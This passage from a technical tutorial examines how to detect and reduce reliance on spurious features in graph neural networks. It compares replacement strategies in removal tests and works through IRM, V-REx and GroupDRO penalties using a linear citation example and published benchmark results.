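For the invariant rule, with weights of 1 and 0, the error is 1 before and after the removal. More generally, if a model's output does not depend on a feature, replacing that feature cannot change the model's accuracy. A drop in accuracy therefore proves that the model uses the feature, but not necessarily as a shortcut. For example, a feature that equals 5 for every node in training carries no information about the label, but the model might use it as a constant offset. Setting it to zero would then shift every prediction.

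Accuracy can also hide reliance, because it changes only when the predicted class changes. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 with the spurious features and 0.60 without them, its accuracy stays the same. Reporting the loss or the predicted probabilities alongside accuracy would reveal the difference.

### Zeros, shuffled values and noise

A trained GCN takes a fixed number of inputs, so removing a feature means replacing it with another value. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of replacement: a fixed neutral value such as zero, a random draw that ignores the remaining features, and a random draw from the values that are plausible given the remaining features. In the linear example, the result differs several-fold depending on which replacement is used.

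| What the ERM rule receives in place of the citation index | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The true index | 0.67 |
| The index's expected value given the venue scores | 1.00 |
| A random draw from the index's distribution given the venue scores | 1.33 |
| Zero | 2.00 |
| The index of another paper, chosen at random | 3.33 |

The second row matches the error of a model trained on venue alone because the expected index for a given $a$ is also $a$, so the prediction becomes $2a/3 + a/3 = a$, the invariant rule. The last row is the highest because another paper's index contains that paper's venue scores and noise, which add error to the prediction. Random noise with the same mean and variance as the index would also give 3.33.

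Researchers disagree about which replacement is right. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* describes an argument from causality theory that removing a feature should break its dependence on the others, so the experimenter should not use venue scores to fill in the missing index. This would rule out the second and third rows. The argument seems right for testing whether a model's output depends on the index at all. But measuring how much information the model would lose requires a replacement that is consistent with the remaining features, since the other replacements add errors of their own.

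In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out a further problem with neural networks: inputs with features removed are out of distribution, and a model's response to them depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. The GCN in Wu and colleagues' experiment was never trained on nodes without $X_2$. It also uses batch normalisation, which at inference typically rescales each layer's values using averages recorded during training. Those averages include the contribution of $X_2$, so zeroing $X_2$ can push every layer's values away from their usual range.

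Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, compared three ways of replacing a feature's values on real graphs: shuffling them among the nodes, setting them to zero, and substituting Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. They scored each feature by how much a GNN's accuracy fell under each replacement, then retrained with only the highest-scoring features. On Cora with its original labels, a GCN retrained with 2% of the features reached 79.2% accuracy when they were chosen by shuffling, 78.9% by noise and 76.1% by zeroing, compared with 85.8% with all the features.

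Navarro and colleagues favour shuffling because it preserves all the values a feature takes. They warn that zeroing also removes variation that was causing errors, so it can understate a feature's importance, especially when neighbours tend to have different labels. Zero is a more reasonable replacement where it occurs naturally, as in a feature that records whether a word appears in a paper.

Message passing weakens the case for shuffling somewhat. Suppose a feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and both classes are equally common. If a node has nine neighbours, all of its own class, the average over the node and its neighbours is +1 or −1. After shuffling, these ten values are nearly independent, so their average is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The averages are then unlike those in training, even though the individual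 values are not. After the first round of message passing, shuffling therefore has much the same effect as zeroing the feature and adding a little noise.

Data with planted spurious features allow a better replacement that keeps the averages realistic. In Wu and colleagues' construction, an experimenter could shift every node's label by one class, with the last class becoming the first, and rerun the second random GNN on the shifted labels with the same environment number. The new $X_2$ would still vary smoothly along the edges, but it would indicate the wrong class at every node. If the classes were of similar size, its overall distribution would hardly change. A GCN that ignored $X_2$ would keep its accuracy, and one that relied on it entirely would score close to zero.

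### Controls for the removal test

The comparison with EERM partly controls for the unfamiliar input, since both models receive it and only the one trained without EERM loses much accuracy. However, EERM trains on graphs with altered edges, which might make a GCN more tolerant of disturbances in general. The smaller drop with EERM could reflect that tolerance as well as lower reliance on $X_2$.

Removing an equally large block of the original features would help to distinguish lower reliance on $X_2$ from general tolerance to missing features. If EERM also lost much less accuracy than ERM when part of $X_1$ was removed, general tolerance would be the likelier explanation. If the two methods lost similar amounts from $X_1$ but very different amounts from $X_2$, the case for lower reliance would be much stronger. In the linear example, zeroing venue raises the ERM rule's error by 4, from 0.67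 to 4.67, while zeroing the index raises it by 1.33.

The blocks need to match in scale as well as in number of columns. Cora's original features record which words appear in each paper, and most words don't, so most values are already zero. Zeroing a block of them would disturb the model less than zeroing the same number of columns in $X_2$, whose values come from a neural network and are probably rarely zero.

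Another control is a model trained from the start without the spurious block. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this approach, called remove and retrain, to check rankings of feature importance. One experiment removed the uninformative features of an artificial dataset first. The retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features had been removed and the removals reached the informative ones.

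The retrained model is a different model, so its accuracy cannot show what the original one relied on. It does provide a useful reference point. Let $\text{Acc}_{\text{all}}$ be the original model's accuracy with all features, $\text{Acc}_{\text{removed}}$ its accuracy without the spurious ones, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{retrained}}$ the accuracy of the new model. The drop then splits into two parts:

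$$\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{removed}} = (\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{retrained}}) + (\text{Acc}_{\text{retrained}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{removed}}).$$

The first part estimates how much the spurious features add to what a model can learn from the others. The second is what the original model loses because it learned to depend on them, plus any effect of the unfamiliar input. In the linear example, the two parts are 1/3 and 1 in squared error. On the planted Cora graph, the first part might well be small, because $X_1$ and the edges determine the labels. A large second part would mean that the ERM-trained GCN had failed to learn much of what it could have learned from $X_1$.

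Retraining is a less reliable test on graphs, because a model can learn labels from the edges even when the features are uninformative. Navarro and colleagues trained a GNN on the original Photo dataset with random noise in place of every node feature, and it still reached 89.9% accuracy, compared to 94.0% with the real features. The noise probably identified each node, which let the network learn which parts of the graph belong to which class. A retrained model's high accuracy therefore does not prove that the remaining features are informative.

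Another option is to set random features to zero during training, so that the model is trained on inputs with missing features. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes this for images, because otherwise accuracy could drop either because information was lost or because the altered image is unlike the training images. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that when the missing features are chosen at random, independently of the input, the model learns to approximate an average over the values they could plausibly have had. This corresponds to the most lenient replacement in the linear example, which has an error of 1. But training this way also discourages reliance on any single block, so the resulting model is no longer an example of plain ERM. The method suits comparisons in which every model is trained with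 the same masking.

A later study avoids replacement altogether by measuring the size of the part of the representation that comes from the spurious features.

### Varying the strength of the spurious link

A single removal test covers one dataset with one strength of correlation. Several studies instead build a series of datasets in which the spurious features become steadily more prominent. Differences in their designs affect what the results mean.

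Wang, Tan and colleagues made a version of Cora called Cora-Mix. They generated invariant and spurious features much as Wu and colleagues did, but gave both blocks the same number of columns and blended them instead of placing them side by side. With a bias ratio $b$, such a blend normally has the form

$$x = (1-b)\,x_{\text{inv}} + b\,x_{\text{spu}} .$$

All the methods Wang, Tan and colleagues tested lost accuracy as the ratio rose, with the sharpest fall between 0 and 0.1. GRM stayed more accurate than the others, most clearly at ratios from 0.5 to 0.9. They conclude that even a small share of spurious features can harm every model.

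Raising $b$ strengthens the spurious features and weakens the invariant ones, so accuracy may fall early simply because the spurious features act like noise and obscure the useful signal. The effect of a given ratio also depends on scale. If typical spurious values were ten times as large as the invariant ones, the spurious features would already contribute more at a ratio of 0.1 (1.0 versus 0.9). A control dataset that replaced $x_{\text{spu}}$ with random values of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from this dilution. The removal test can't show this, because every column contains both kinds of feature and zeroing any column removes both.

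*Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* keeps the original features and adds spurious ones. One of its datasets, COLLAB, records 16 years of academic collaboration, and the task is to predict which researchers will work together next. For each time step, the experimenters sampled some of the next step's true links and constructed extra node features from which a model could reconstruct them. The sampling rate averaged 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in training but 0.1 in testing, so a model that learned to rely on the added features would perform worse in testing, when they revealed far fewer of the true links.

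The table gives the training AUC score followed by the testing AUC score, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. DySAT is an ordinary network for graphs that change over time, and EvoGOOD is the study's proposed method.

| Method | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.6 | Rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 84.7 → 70.2 | 89.8 → 64.0 | 94.0 → 62.2 |
| IRM | 85.2 → 69.4 | 89.5 → 64.0 | 95.0 → 62.7 |
| V-REx | 84.8 → 70.4 | 89.8 → 64.0 | 94.1 → 62.2 |
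| EERM | 81.7 → 62.3 | 87.4 → 62.5 | 92.0 → 62.6 |
| EvoGOOD | 93.1 → 93.1 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 93.0 → 93.0 |

As the leak rate in training increases, DySAT's training score rises by about nine points and its test score falls by eight, because the model relies more on the leak. Dilution cannot explain these changes, since the original features are the same at every rate and the test rate is always 0.1. EvoGOOD's scores barely change, as expected of a model that ignores the planted features.

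IRM and V-REx, two methods that penalise differences between environments, did no better than DySAT. This is weak evidence about the methods, because they need environment labels and the experiment provided none. EERM does not need such labels, but its test score at a rate of 0.4 was already as low as the others' at 0.8. The results on Cora and Photo were much more favourable to EERM, although Wu and colleagues tested it on node classification rather than link prediction.

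The same study also tested node classification on artificial graphs. One factor in each graph always had the same relation to the class, while another correlated with the class at a level of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in training and 0 in testing. As the training level rose from 0.4 to 0.8, DySAT's test accuracy fell from 41.0% to 30.9% and V-REx's from 41.8% to 29.6%. EERM's fell only from 37.2% to 34.0%, so it was more accurate than DySAT and V-REx at 0.8 despite being less accurate at 0.4. EvoGOOD's fell from 44.3% to 39.8%. No method was tested with a training level of 0, so the results don't show how much a level of 0.4 had already reduced accuracy.

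Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, vary the number of spurious columns, from 20 to 160. They work with Cora, two other citation networks and a social network of music listeners, and keep the real labels. A random GNN turns the labels and edges into invariant features. A second random network turns noise centred on the environment number into spurious features. They add the two together and place the sum beside the original features:

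$$X = [X_{\text{ori}},\; X_{\text{inv}} + X_{\text{spu}}].$$

Five environments provide three graphs for training, one for validation and one for testing. Every method became less accurate as the number of spurious columns grew, but Sun, Li and colleagues' own method, which samples random walks through the graph, remained the most accurate.

The spurious part of this construction does not depend on the label, so it offers no shortcut within an environment, but it does shift a very useful feature. Suppose the invariant value is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the environments add 1, 2 and 3 in training and 5 in testing. In training, class A has values of 2, 3 and 4 and class B has values of 0, 1 and 2. In testing, class B has a value of 4, which in training belonged only to class A. The model goes wrong because the input has moved to an unfamiliar range, as in the covariate version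 of the four-class example, not because it learned to predict the label from a spurious feature.

A removal test on these data would therefore be easy to misread. Zeroing the summed block $X_{\text{inv}} + X_{\text{spu}}$ would also remove $X_{\text{inv}}$, which the experimenter made from the labels, so a large drop in performance would not show that the model relied on a shortcut. The fair comparison is between $X_{\text{inv}} + X_{\text{spu}}$ and $X_{\text{inv}}$ alone, which is possible because the experimenter generated both. The number of columns is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The two blocks must have the same width to be added, so more spurious columns would also mean more columns made from the labels.

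### When nobody knows which features are spurious

In most real datasets there is no block marked $X_2$. One option is to test every feature in turn. Navarro and colleagues define the importance of feature $m$ as

$$\delta_m = \text{Acc}(X) - \text{Acc}(\tilde X^{(m)}),$$

where $\tilde X^{(m)}$ is the feature table with column $m$ shuffled, and they average this over several random shuffles on validation nodes. The calculation needs no retraining and works with any GNN.

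Navarro and colleagues use the score to discard unhelpful features during training. But the score measures importance, and a shortcut that predicts well counts as important, so this procedure would keep the citation index if the validation nodes came from the training environment.

Scores from a second environment can distinguish the two kinds of feature. The table shows this for the ERM rule in the linear example, with one feature set to zero at a time.

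| Feature set to zero | Change in error, training environments | Change in error, new environment with $\epsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Citation index | +1.33 | −1.33 |

Removing venue raises the error equally in both environments. Removing the index raises the error in training but lowers it from 3.33 to 2 in the new environment. A feature whose importance shrinks or changes sign between environments is a good candidate for a spurious one. The comparison requires some labelled nodes from the new environment, but far fewer than training a model there would. It can also miss a spurious feature whose importance is the same in both environments but would change in a third.

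Testing one feature at a time underestimates the model's reliance on them when several carry the same information. Suppose the dataset contains two identical copies of the citation index and the model gives each a weight of 1/6. Zeroing one copy raises the training error from 0.67 to 1.00, while zeroing both raises it to 2.00, so the two separate increases add up to only half of the joint increase. Retraining without one copy would not raise the error, because the model could shift all the weight to the other. With hundreds of overlapping word features, as in Cora, every individual score could be close to zero even if the model relied heavily on the group.

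It makes sense to remove related features together, such as those that come from one database or accumulate with time. In a citation network, someone who suspects that the model relies on publication year could remove the citation index along with any other counts that grow as a paper ages. Choosing these groups requires knowing how the data was produced, which can't be learned from the model or its accuracy.

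If a researcher doesn't know which features might be spurious, they can plant a spurious feature in the dataset at several strengths and remove it at inference. The result indicates how readily a given GNN learns a shortcut on that graph under a given training method, but not whether the original features already contain one.

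## Training with known environments: penalties on the risk

If every training node has an environment label, a training method can use the model's risk in each environment, not just the average risk that ERM minimises. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. IRMv1 is its practical form. V-REx penalises differences between the environments' risks, and group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the highest of those risks.

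The linear citation example shows what each method does. Suppose the papers come from two equally large training environments. The environment term $\epsilon$ has variance $v_e = 0$ in one, the steady environment, and $v_e = 4$ in the other, the erratic one. A rule with weight $\theta_1$ on venue and $\theta_2$ on the citation index has the risk

$$R_e = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2\,\overline{a^2} + (1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2(1 + v_e).$$

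The average variance is 2, so ERM puts a weight of 1/4 on the index and 3/4 on venue. Its risk is 0.625 in the steady environment and 0.875 in the erratic one, while the invariant rule has a risk of 1 in both. ERM's rule again has the lower training risk, but the gap between its two risks suggests that it relies on a spurious feature.

### IRM as a two-level problem

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that makes predictions from it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* defines the problem as

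$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ in every training environment } e.$$

In the example, a representation that keeps both features fails this condition because the best weight on the index is $1/(2+v_e)$, which is 1/2 in the steady environment and 1/6 in the erratic one. A representation that keeps only the venue satisfies the condition, since the best weight on venue is 1 in both environments. The condition therefore excludes the index even though using it lowers the risk.

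The problem has two levels because each change to the representation requires finding the best classifier in each environment again, which is impractical for a neural network. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) replaces this inner search with the condition that the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the classifier $w$ is zero. If the risk is convex in $w$, this condition is equivalent to $w$ being the best classifier in every environment.

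*Invariant Risk Minimization* shows why a simpler penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and each environment's best one, works badly. Suppose the representation contains the venue average and $c$ times the citation index. The environments' best weights on the second component are $1/(2c)$ and $1/(6c)$, which differ by 0.33 when $c = 1$ and by 33 when $c = 0.01$. The penalty grows as the representation gets closer to dropping the index, then vanishes suddenly at $c = 0$, so gradient descent would tend to increase $c$.

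### IRMv1 and its gradient penalty

IRMv1 fixes the classifier at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ becomes the whole model, and penalises the squared gradient:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \Big].$$

The classifier $w$ is fixed because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without making the model any more invariant. Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ would leave every prediction the same but halve the gradient, and repeating this would push the penalty towards zero.

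For squared error, the gradient is twice the average of $\hat y(\hat y - y)$. It is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a common factor cannot reduce the risk. At the ERM rule, it is −0.25 in the steady environment, where slightly larger predictions would reduce the risk, and +0.25 in the erratic one, where slightly smaller predictions would. The two gradients average to zero because ERM minimises the average risk. Squaring them prevents this cancellation, so the ERM rule has a penalty of 0.0625 in each environment, while the invariant rule has none.

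At each training step, the method computes the risk and this gradient for every environment, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total risk plus penalty. Squaring a gradient from a small batch would overestimate the penalty, because random error also becomes positive when squared. *Invariant Risk Minimization* avoids this by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches.

A model that predicts 0 for every paper also has no penalty, because rescaling a prediction of 0 still gives 0. If $\overline{a^2} = 9$, as in the removal test, the model's risk is 10, so the average-risk term rules it out. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists several later methods that build on the IRMv1 penalty.

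### V-REx and its variance penalty

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx. With $m$ environments and the average risk $\bar R$, its objective can be written as

$$\min_\theta\ \bar R + \beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_e (R_e - \bar R)^2 .$$

The reasoning is that future environments may differ from one another in the same ways as the training environments, but by more. If a model's risk is the same in every training environment, that risk should not change much when the differences grow.

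The gradient of this objective is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big[\,1 + 2\beta (R_e - \bar R)\,\big]\,\nabla R_e ,$$

so each update gives more weight to environments with above-average risk. At the ERM rule the two risks are 0.125 either side of their mean. With $\beta = 16$, the erratic environment gets a weight of 5 and the steady one a weight of −3. The negative weight means that training deliberately increases the risk in the steady environment, where the index works best.

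The variance of ERM's risks is $0.125^2 \approx 0.0156$, and that of the invariant rule's is 0. But no finite $\beta$ removes the index completely. The best weights still sum to 1, which leaves the objective

$$1 - 2\theta_2 + 4\theta_2^2 + 4\beta\theta_2^4 .$$

Near $\theta_2 = 0$, the penalty grows with the fourth power of the weight, while the benefit of using the index is proportional to the weight, so a small nonzero weight always lowers the total objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weight of about 0.15 at $\beta = 16$ and 0.05 at $\beta = 1000$. For large $\beta$ the weight is roughly $1/(2\beta^{1/3})$, so halving it requires making $\beta$ eight times as large.

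Penalising the standard deviation of the risks instead would leave a weight of $1/(4+2\beta)$ in this example, or 0.03 at $\beta = 16$. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacked theoretical support. They propose a slightly different penalty and a theory-based way to choose its strength.

Values of $\beta$ are not comparable between papers. The original V-REx objective sums the risks instead of averaging them, so with two environments, $\beta = 16$ here corresponds to $\beta = 32$ in that objective. Wu and colleagues put the weight on the average risk instead of the variance, so the same setting is $\beta = 1/16$ in their notation, and a smaller value means a stronger penalty.

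### GroupDRO and the worst environment

GroupDRO minimises the highest risk:

$$\min_\theta \max_e R_e(\theta).$$

This follows from the goal of doing well in the worst environment, if the training environments are a fair guide to later ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train with this objective by giving each environment a weight $q_e$. Slightly simplified, each step multiplies $q_e$ by $\exp(\eta R_e)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model to reduce $\sum_e q_e R_e$. If the weights start equal and the risks are those of ERM, one step with $\eta = 1$ would change the weights to 0.44 for the steady environment and 0.56 for the erratic one.

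The erratic environment has the higher risk whenever the model uses the index, so GroupDRO keeps increasing that environment's weight. It eventually learns the ERM rule for that environment alone, which puts a weight of 1/6 on the index. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a more general result: under certain conditions, the worst-case solution is a stationary point (a zero-gradient point) of some weighted average of the environments' risks. Reweighting the data changes how much the model relies on the index but does not remove the incentive to use it.

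Negative environment weights can reduce the model's reliance on the index further. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also describes a minimax version that allows environment weights as low as $-k$, with GroupDRO as the case $k = 0$. In this example, the minimax version gives the steady environment a weight of $-k$ and the erratic one $1+k$, which reduces the model's weight on the index to $1/(6+4k)$.

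The table compares the methods in the two training environments and in a new one with $\epsilon = 5$. The IRMv1 row assumes that $\overline{a^2} = 9$.

| Method | Weight on citation index | Risk, steady | Risk, erratic | Risk at $\epsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 2.19 |
| GroupDRO | 0.167 | 0.722 | 0.833 | 1.42 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 16$ | 0.147 | 0.749 | 0.836 | 1.29 |
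| V-REx, $\beta = 1000$ | 0.047 | 0.911 | 0.920 | 0.97 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 1000$ | 0.030 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.96 |
| Invariant rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining reliance is not necessarily harmful. With $\beta = 1000$, the V-REx rule is still slightly better than the invariant rule at $\epsilon = 5$, and becomes worse only when $|\epsilon|$ exceeds about 6.4. The ERM rule becomes worse than the invariant rule when $|\epsilon|$ exceeds about 2.4.

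### When the network fits every training example

No rule in the linear example can bring the risk to zero, but a large neural network often can. Every training risk is then zero, so the worst risk, the variance and the IRMv1 gradients are also zero. The penalties are therefore the same for a network that memorised the exceptions to a shortcut and one that never used the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this with GroupDRO on two image datasets. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond or dark hair, and hair color correlates with gender. Each group combined a label with a value of the spurious attribute. One such group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

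| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits the data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

GroupDRO worked well only with measures that kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly, and those measures made ERM worse on these groups. A GNN with few labelled nodes could easily fit them all, so anyone using these objectives should check that the training risks have not all fallen to zero.

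### Why the variance needs the average risk

Wu and colleagues motivate their variance penalty with the proposition that, in the linear example, the variance of the risks across environments is minimized if and only if $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. The "if" part is true because the invariant rule has the same risk in every environment, but the "only if" part needs a further condition.

Setting $\theta_2 = 0$ in the risk formula leaves

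$$R_e = (\theta_1 - 1)^2\,\overline{a^2} + 1 .$$

If the venue scores have the same distribution in every environment, this risk is the same everywhere for any $\theta_1$. When $\overline{a^2} = 9$, a rule that predicts 0 for every paper has a risk of 10 in both environments, and a rule with $\theta_1 = 5$ has a risk of 145 in both. The variance of the risk across environments is therefore zero for both rules, as it is for the invariant rule.

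The proof obtains $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$ by setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ to zero. In the two-environment example, however, the variance is $4\theta_2^4$, which does not depend on $\theta_1$, so that derivative is zero for every $\theta_1$. Minimizing the variance therefore removes the second feature by setting $\theta_2$ to zero, but it does not determine the weight $\theta_1$ on the remaining feature.

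The proposition does not affect the objective that Wu and colleagues train, because that objective includes the average risk, which is lowest at $\theta_1 = 1$ once the index is gone. The proposition does matter for choosing the penalty weight, because a very strong variance penalty leaves the average risk with little influence, and training may then settle on a model that is equally poor in every environment.

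### Label noise that differs between environments

V-REx assumes that a model using only invariant features has the same risk in every environment. This assumption fails if labels are harder to predict in some environments, for instance because the sub-areas of recent papers are less settled.

Suppose the label noise $n_1$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while $\epsilon$ has variance 4 in the first and 0 in the second. The invariant rule's risks are now 1 and 2, so V-REx penalises it. With weights that sum to 1, the risks are

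$$R_1 = (1-\theta_2)^2 + 5\theta_2^2, \qquad R_2 = 2(1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2 .$$

ERM gives the citation index a weight of 1/3, which makes the risk 1 in both environments. The variance of the risks is then zero and their average is as low as possible, so V-REx leaves the ERM rule unchanged at any $\beta$. GroupDRO also gives the index a weight of 1/3. Both methods rely on differences in risk between environments, and there are none here because the index is more useful in the environment with noisier labels, which offsets the extra noise.

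IRMv1 does penalize the ERM rule, where its gradients of +2/3 and −2/3 give a penalty of 0.44 in each environment. The invariant rule still has no penalty, because extra label noise raises the risk without changing the best weight on venue.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this weakness. It proves that equal risks lead to the true causes of the label, but the proofs assume that the label is equally predictable for every input. In its experiments on artificial data, V-REx performed poorly when label noise differed between environments, whereas IRM succeeded. V-REx responds to any difference in risk, so it did better than IRM when the input distribution also changed between environments.

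### What happened on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, an image dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, is the standard test of these methods. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

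| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| GroupDRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

GroupDRO fails because it minimises error in the worst training environment, where predicting from colour gives an error of 20%, compared with 25% for a perfect shape rule. This result depends heavily on how the experimenter defines the groups. If the groups combined colour and label, as in Waterbirds, a colour rule would be wrong about every image in two of the four groups. V-REx succeeds partly because the share of wrong labels is the same in both environments.

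*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that the comparison included results tuned on the test set. It also tested V-REx on DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, choosing settings only by validation accuracy in the training environments. It compared the V-REx scores with those the suite's creators had published for ERM and IRM. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. On three sets of ordinary images, the methods scored within two points of one another. Choosing settings this way tends to undo the penalty's effect, because a model that uses colour scores higher on held-out images from the training environments.

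### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough in the linear example because only the index changed between them. Suppose the venue scores also vary more in one environment, so that $\overline{a^2}$ is 5 where $\epsilon$ has variance 0, and 1 where $\epsilon$ has variance 4. The label noise has variance 1 in both. A rule with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 1/7$ then has a risk of 0.857 in both environments, so V-REx gives it no penalty, and its risk is lower than the invariant rule's. IRMv1 gives no penalty to a similar rule, with weights of about 0.88 and 1/7. Adding a third environment, where $\overline{a^2} = 5$ and $\epsilon$ has variance 4, would make both penalties nonzero.

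*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments carries over to all environments if there are at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments. Here $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. With two features and a rank of 1, the formula gives three environments. With 100 features and a rank of 10, it gives 100. The paper calls this bound pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in its experiments, but it has no equivalent guarantee for non-linear models.

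*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) studies a model in which only the spurious features change between environments. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM with a linear classifier is guaranteed to find the best invariant rule in this model if there are more training environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, IRMv1 can fail badly in new environments even when its penalty is close to zero.

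Two training environments may be too few to expose a spurious feature. Suppose a network records both citations and downloads. Apart from noise, citations equal the label in the first environment and twice the label in the second, while downloads equal twice the label in the first and the label in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum is three times the label in both, so comparing the two environments cannot show that the sum is spurious. A third environment where both features equal twice the label would show it, because the sum there would be four times the label. Graph datasets often contain fewer than five graphs, so they may have many such features.

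### What the scalar classifier misses

IRMv1 can also miss violations of the full IRM condition, because it only tests whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would reduce the loss. Suppose a model predicts 1 for half the papers and 2 for the rest. In one environment their average labels are 1 and 2, as predicted. In another they are 3 and 1, so the order has reversed. The average of $\hat y(\hat y - y)$ is still zero in both environments, because the terms $1 \times (1-3)$ and $2 \times (2-1)$ cancel in the second. An unrestricted classifier would map the two predictions to different labels in each environment, which violates the IRM condition.

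*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes IRMv1 as a two-step relaxation of IRM, first to a scalar classifier and then to a penalty. It shows that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems with unlimited data, and can then do worse than ERM in new environments. In the example above, the model predicts poorly in the second environment, so the average-risk term would probably push it towards a better rule, but that improvement would come from ordinary training rather than the penalty.

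The relaxation helps when data is limited. Sampling noise might make the best weight on venue 1.01 in one sample and 0.98 in another, and an exact condition would then reject venue as well. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* notes that IRMv1 with a fixed $\lambda$ tolerates this noise better.

### Diversity matters more than the number of environments

Several nearly identical environments may help less than two very different ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how different environments are with a separation parameter $\gamma$, based on how much the expected value of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones, changes between environments. They mainly analyse linear models in which each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and only the multiple changes between environments.

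If the multiples are the same everywhere, the environments have identical distributions and no amount of data can identify the invariant features. Otherwise, under further conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions out of $d$ and $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. The environments must also differ in enough directions to expose every spurious feature. One sufficient condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, in line with the earlier count.

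Penalties on the risk can sometimes help even when $\gamma = 0$. In the two-environment citation example, $\gamma = 0$ because the expected index given the venue scores is the same in both environments. V-REx and IRMv1 still reduce the weight on the index because its noise differs between the environments, and $\gamma$ does not measure differences in noise.

Zhou and colleagues tested the role of diversity on the three image datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

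| Dataset and method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, ERM | 54% | 76% |
| ColoredMNIST, IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA, ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA, IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds, IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 79% | 87% |

Every method improved with diversity, and even ERM, which ignores environment labels, improved by 13 to 22 points. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means the experimenters removed the spurious bias shared by the environments, so the shortcut was also less useful. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds. These results support collecting data in which the shortcut often fails, but they are weak evidence that the penalties need diversity to work.

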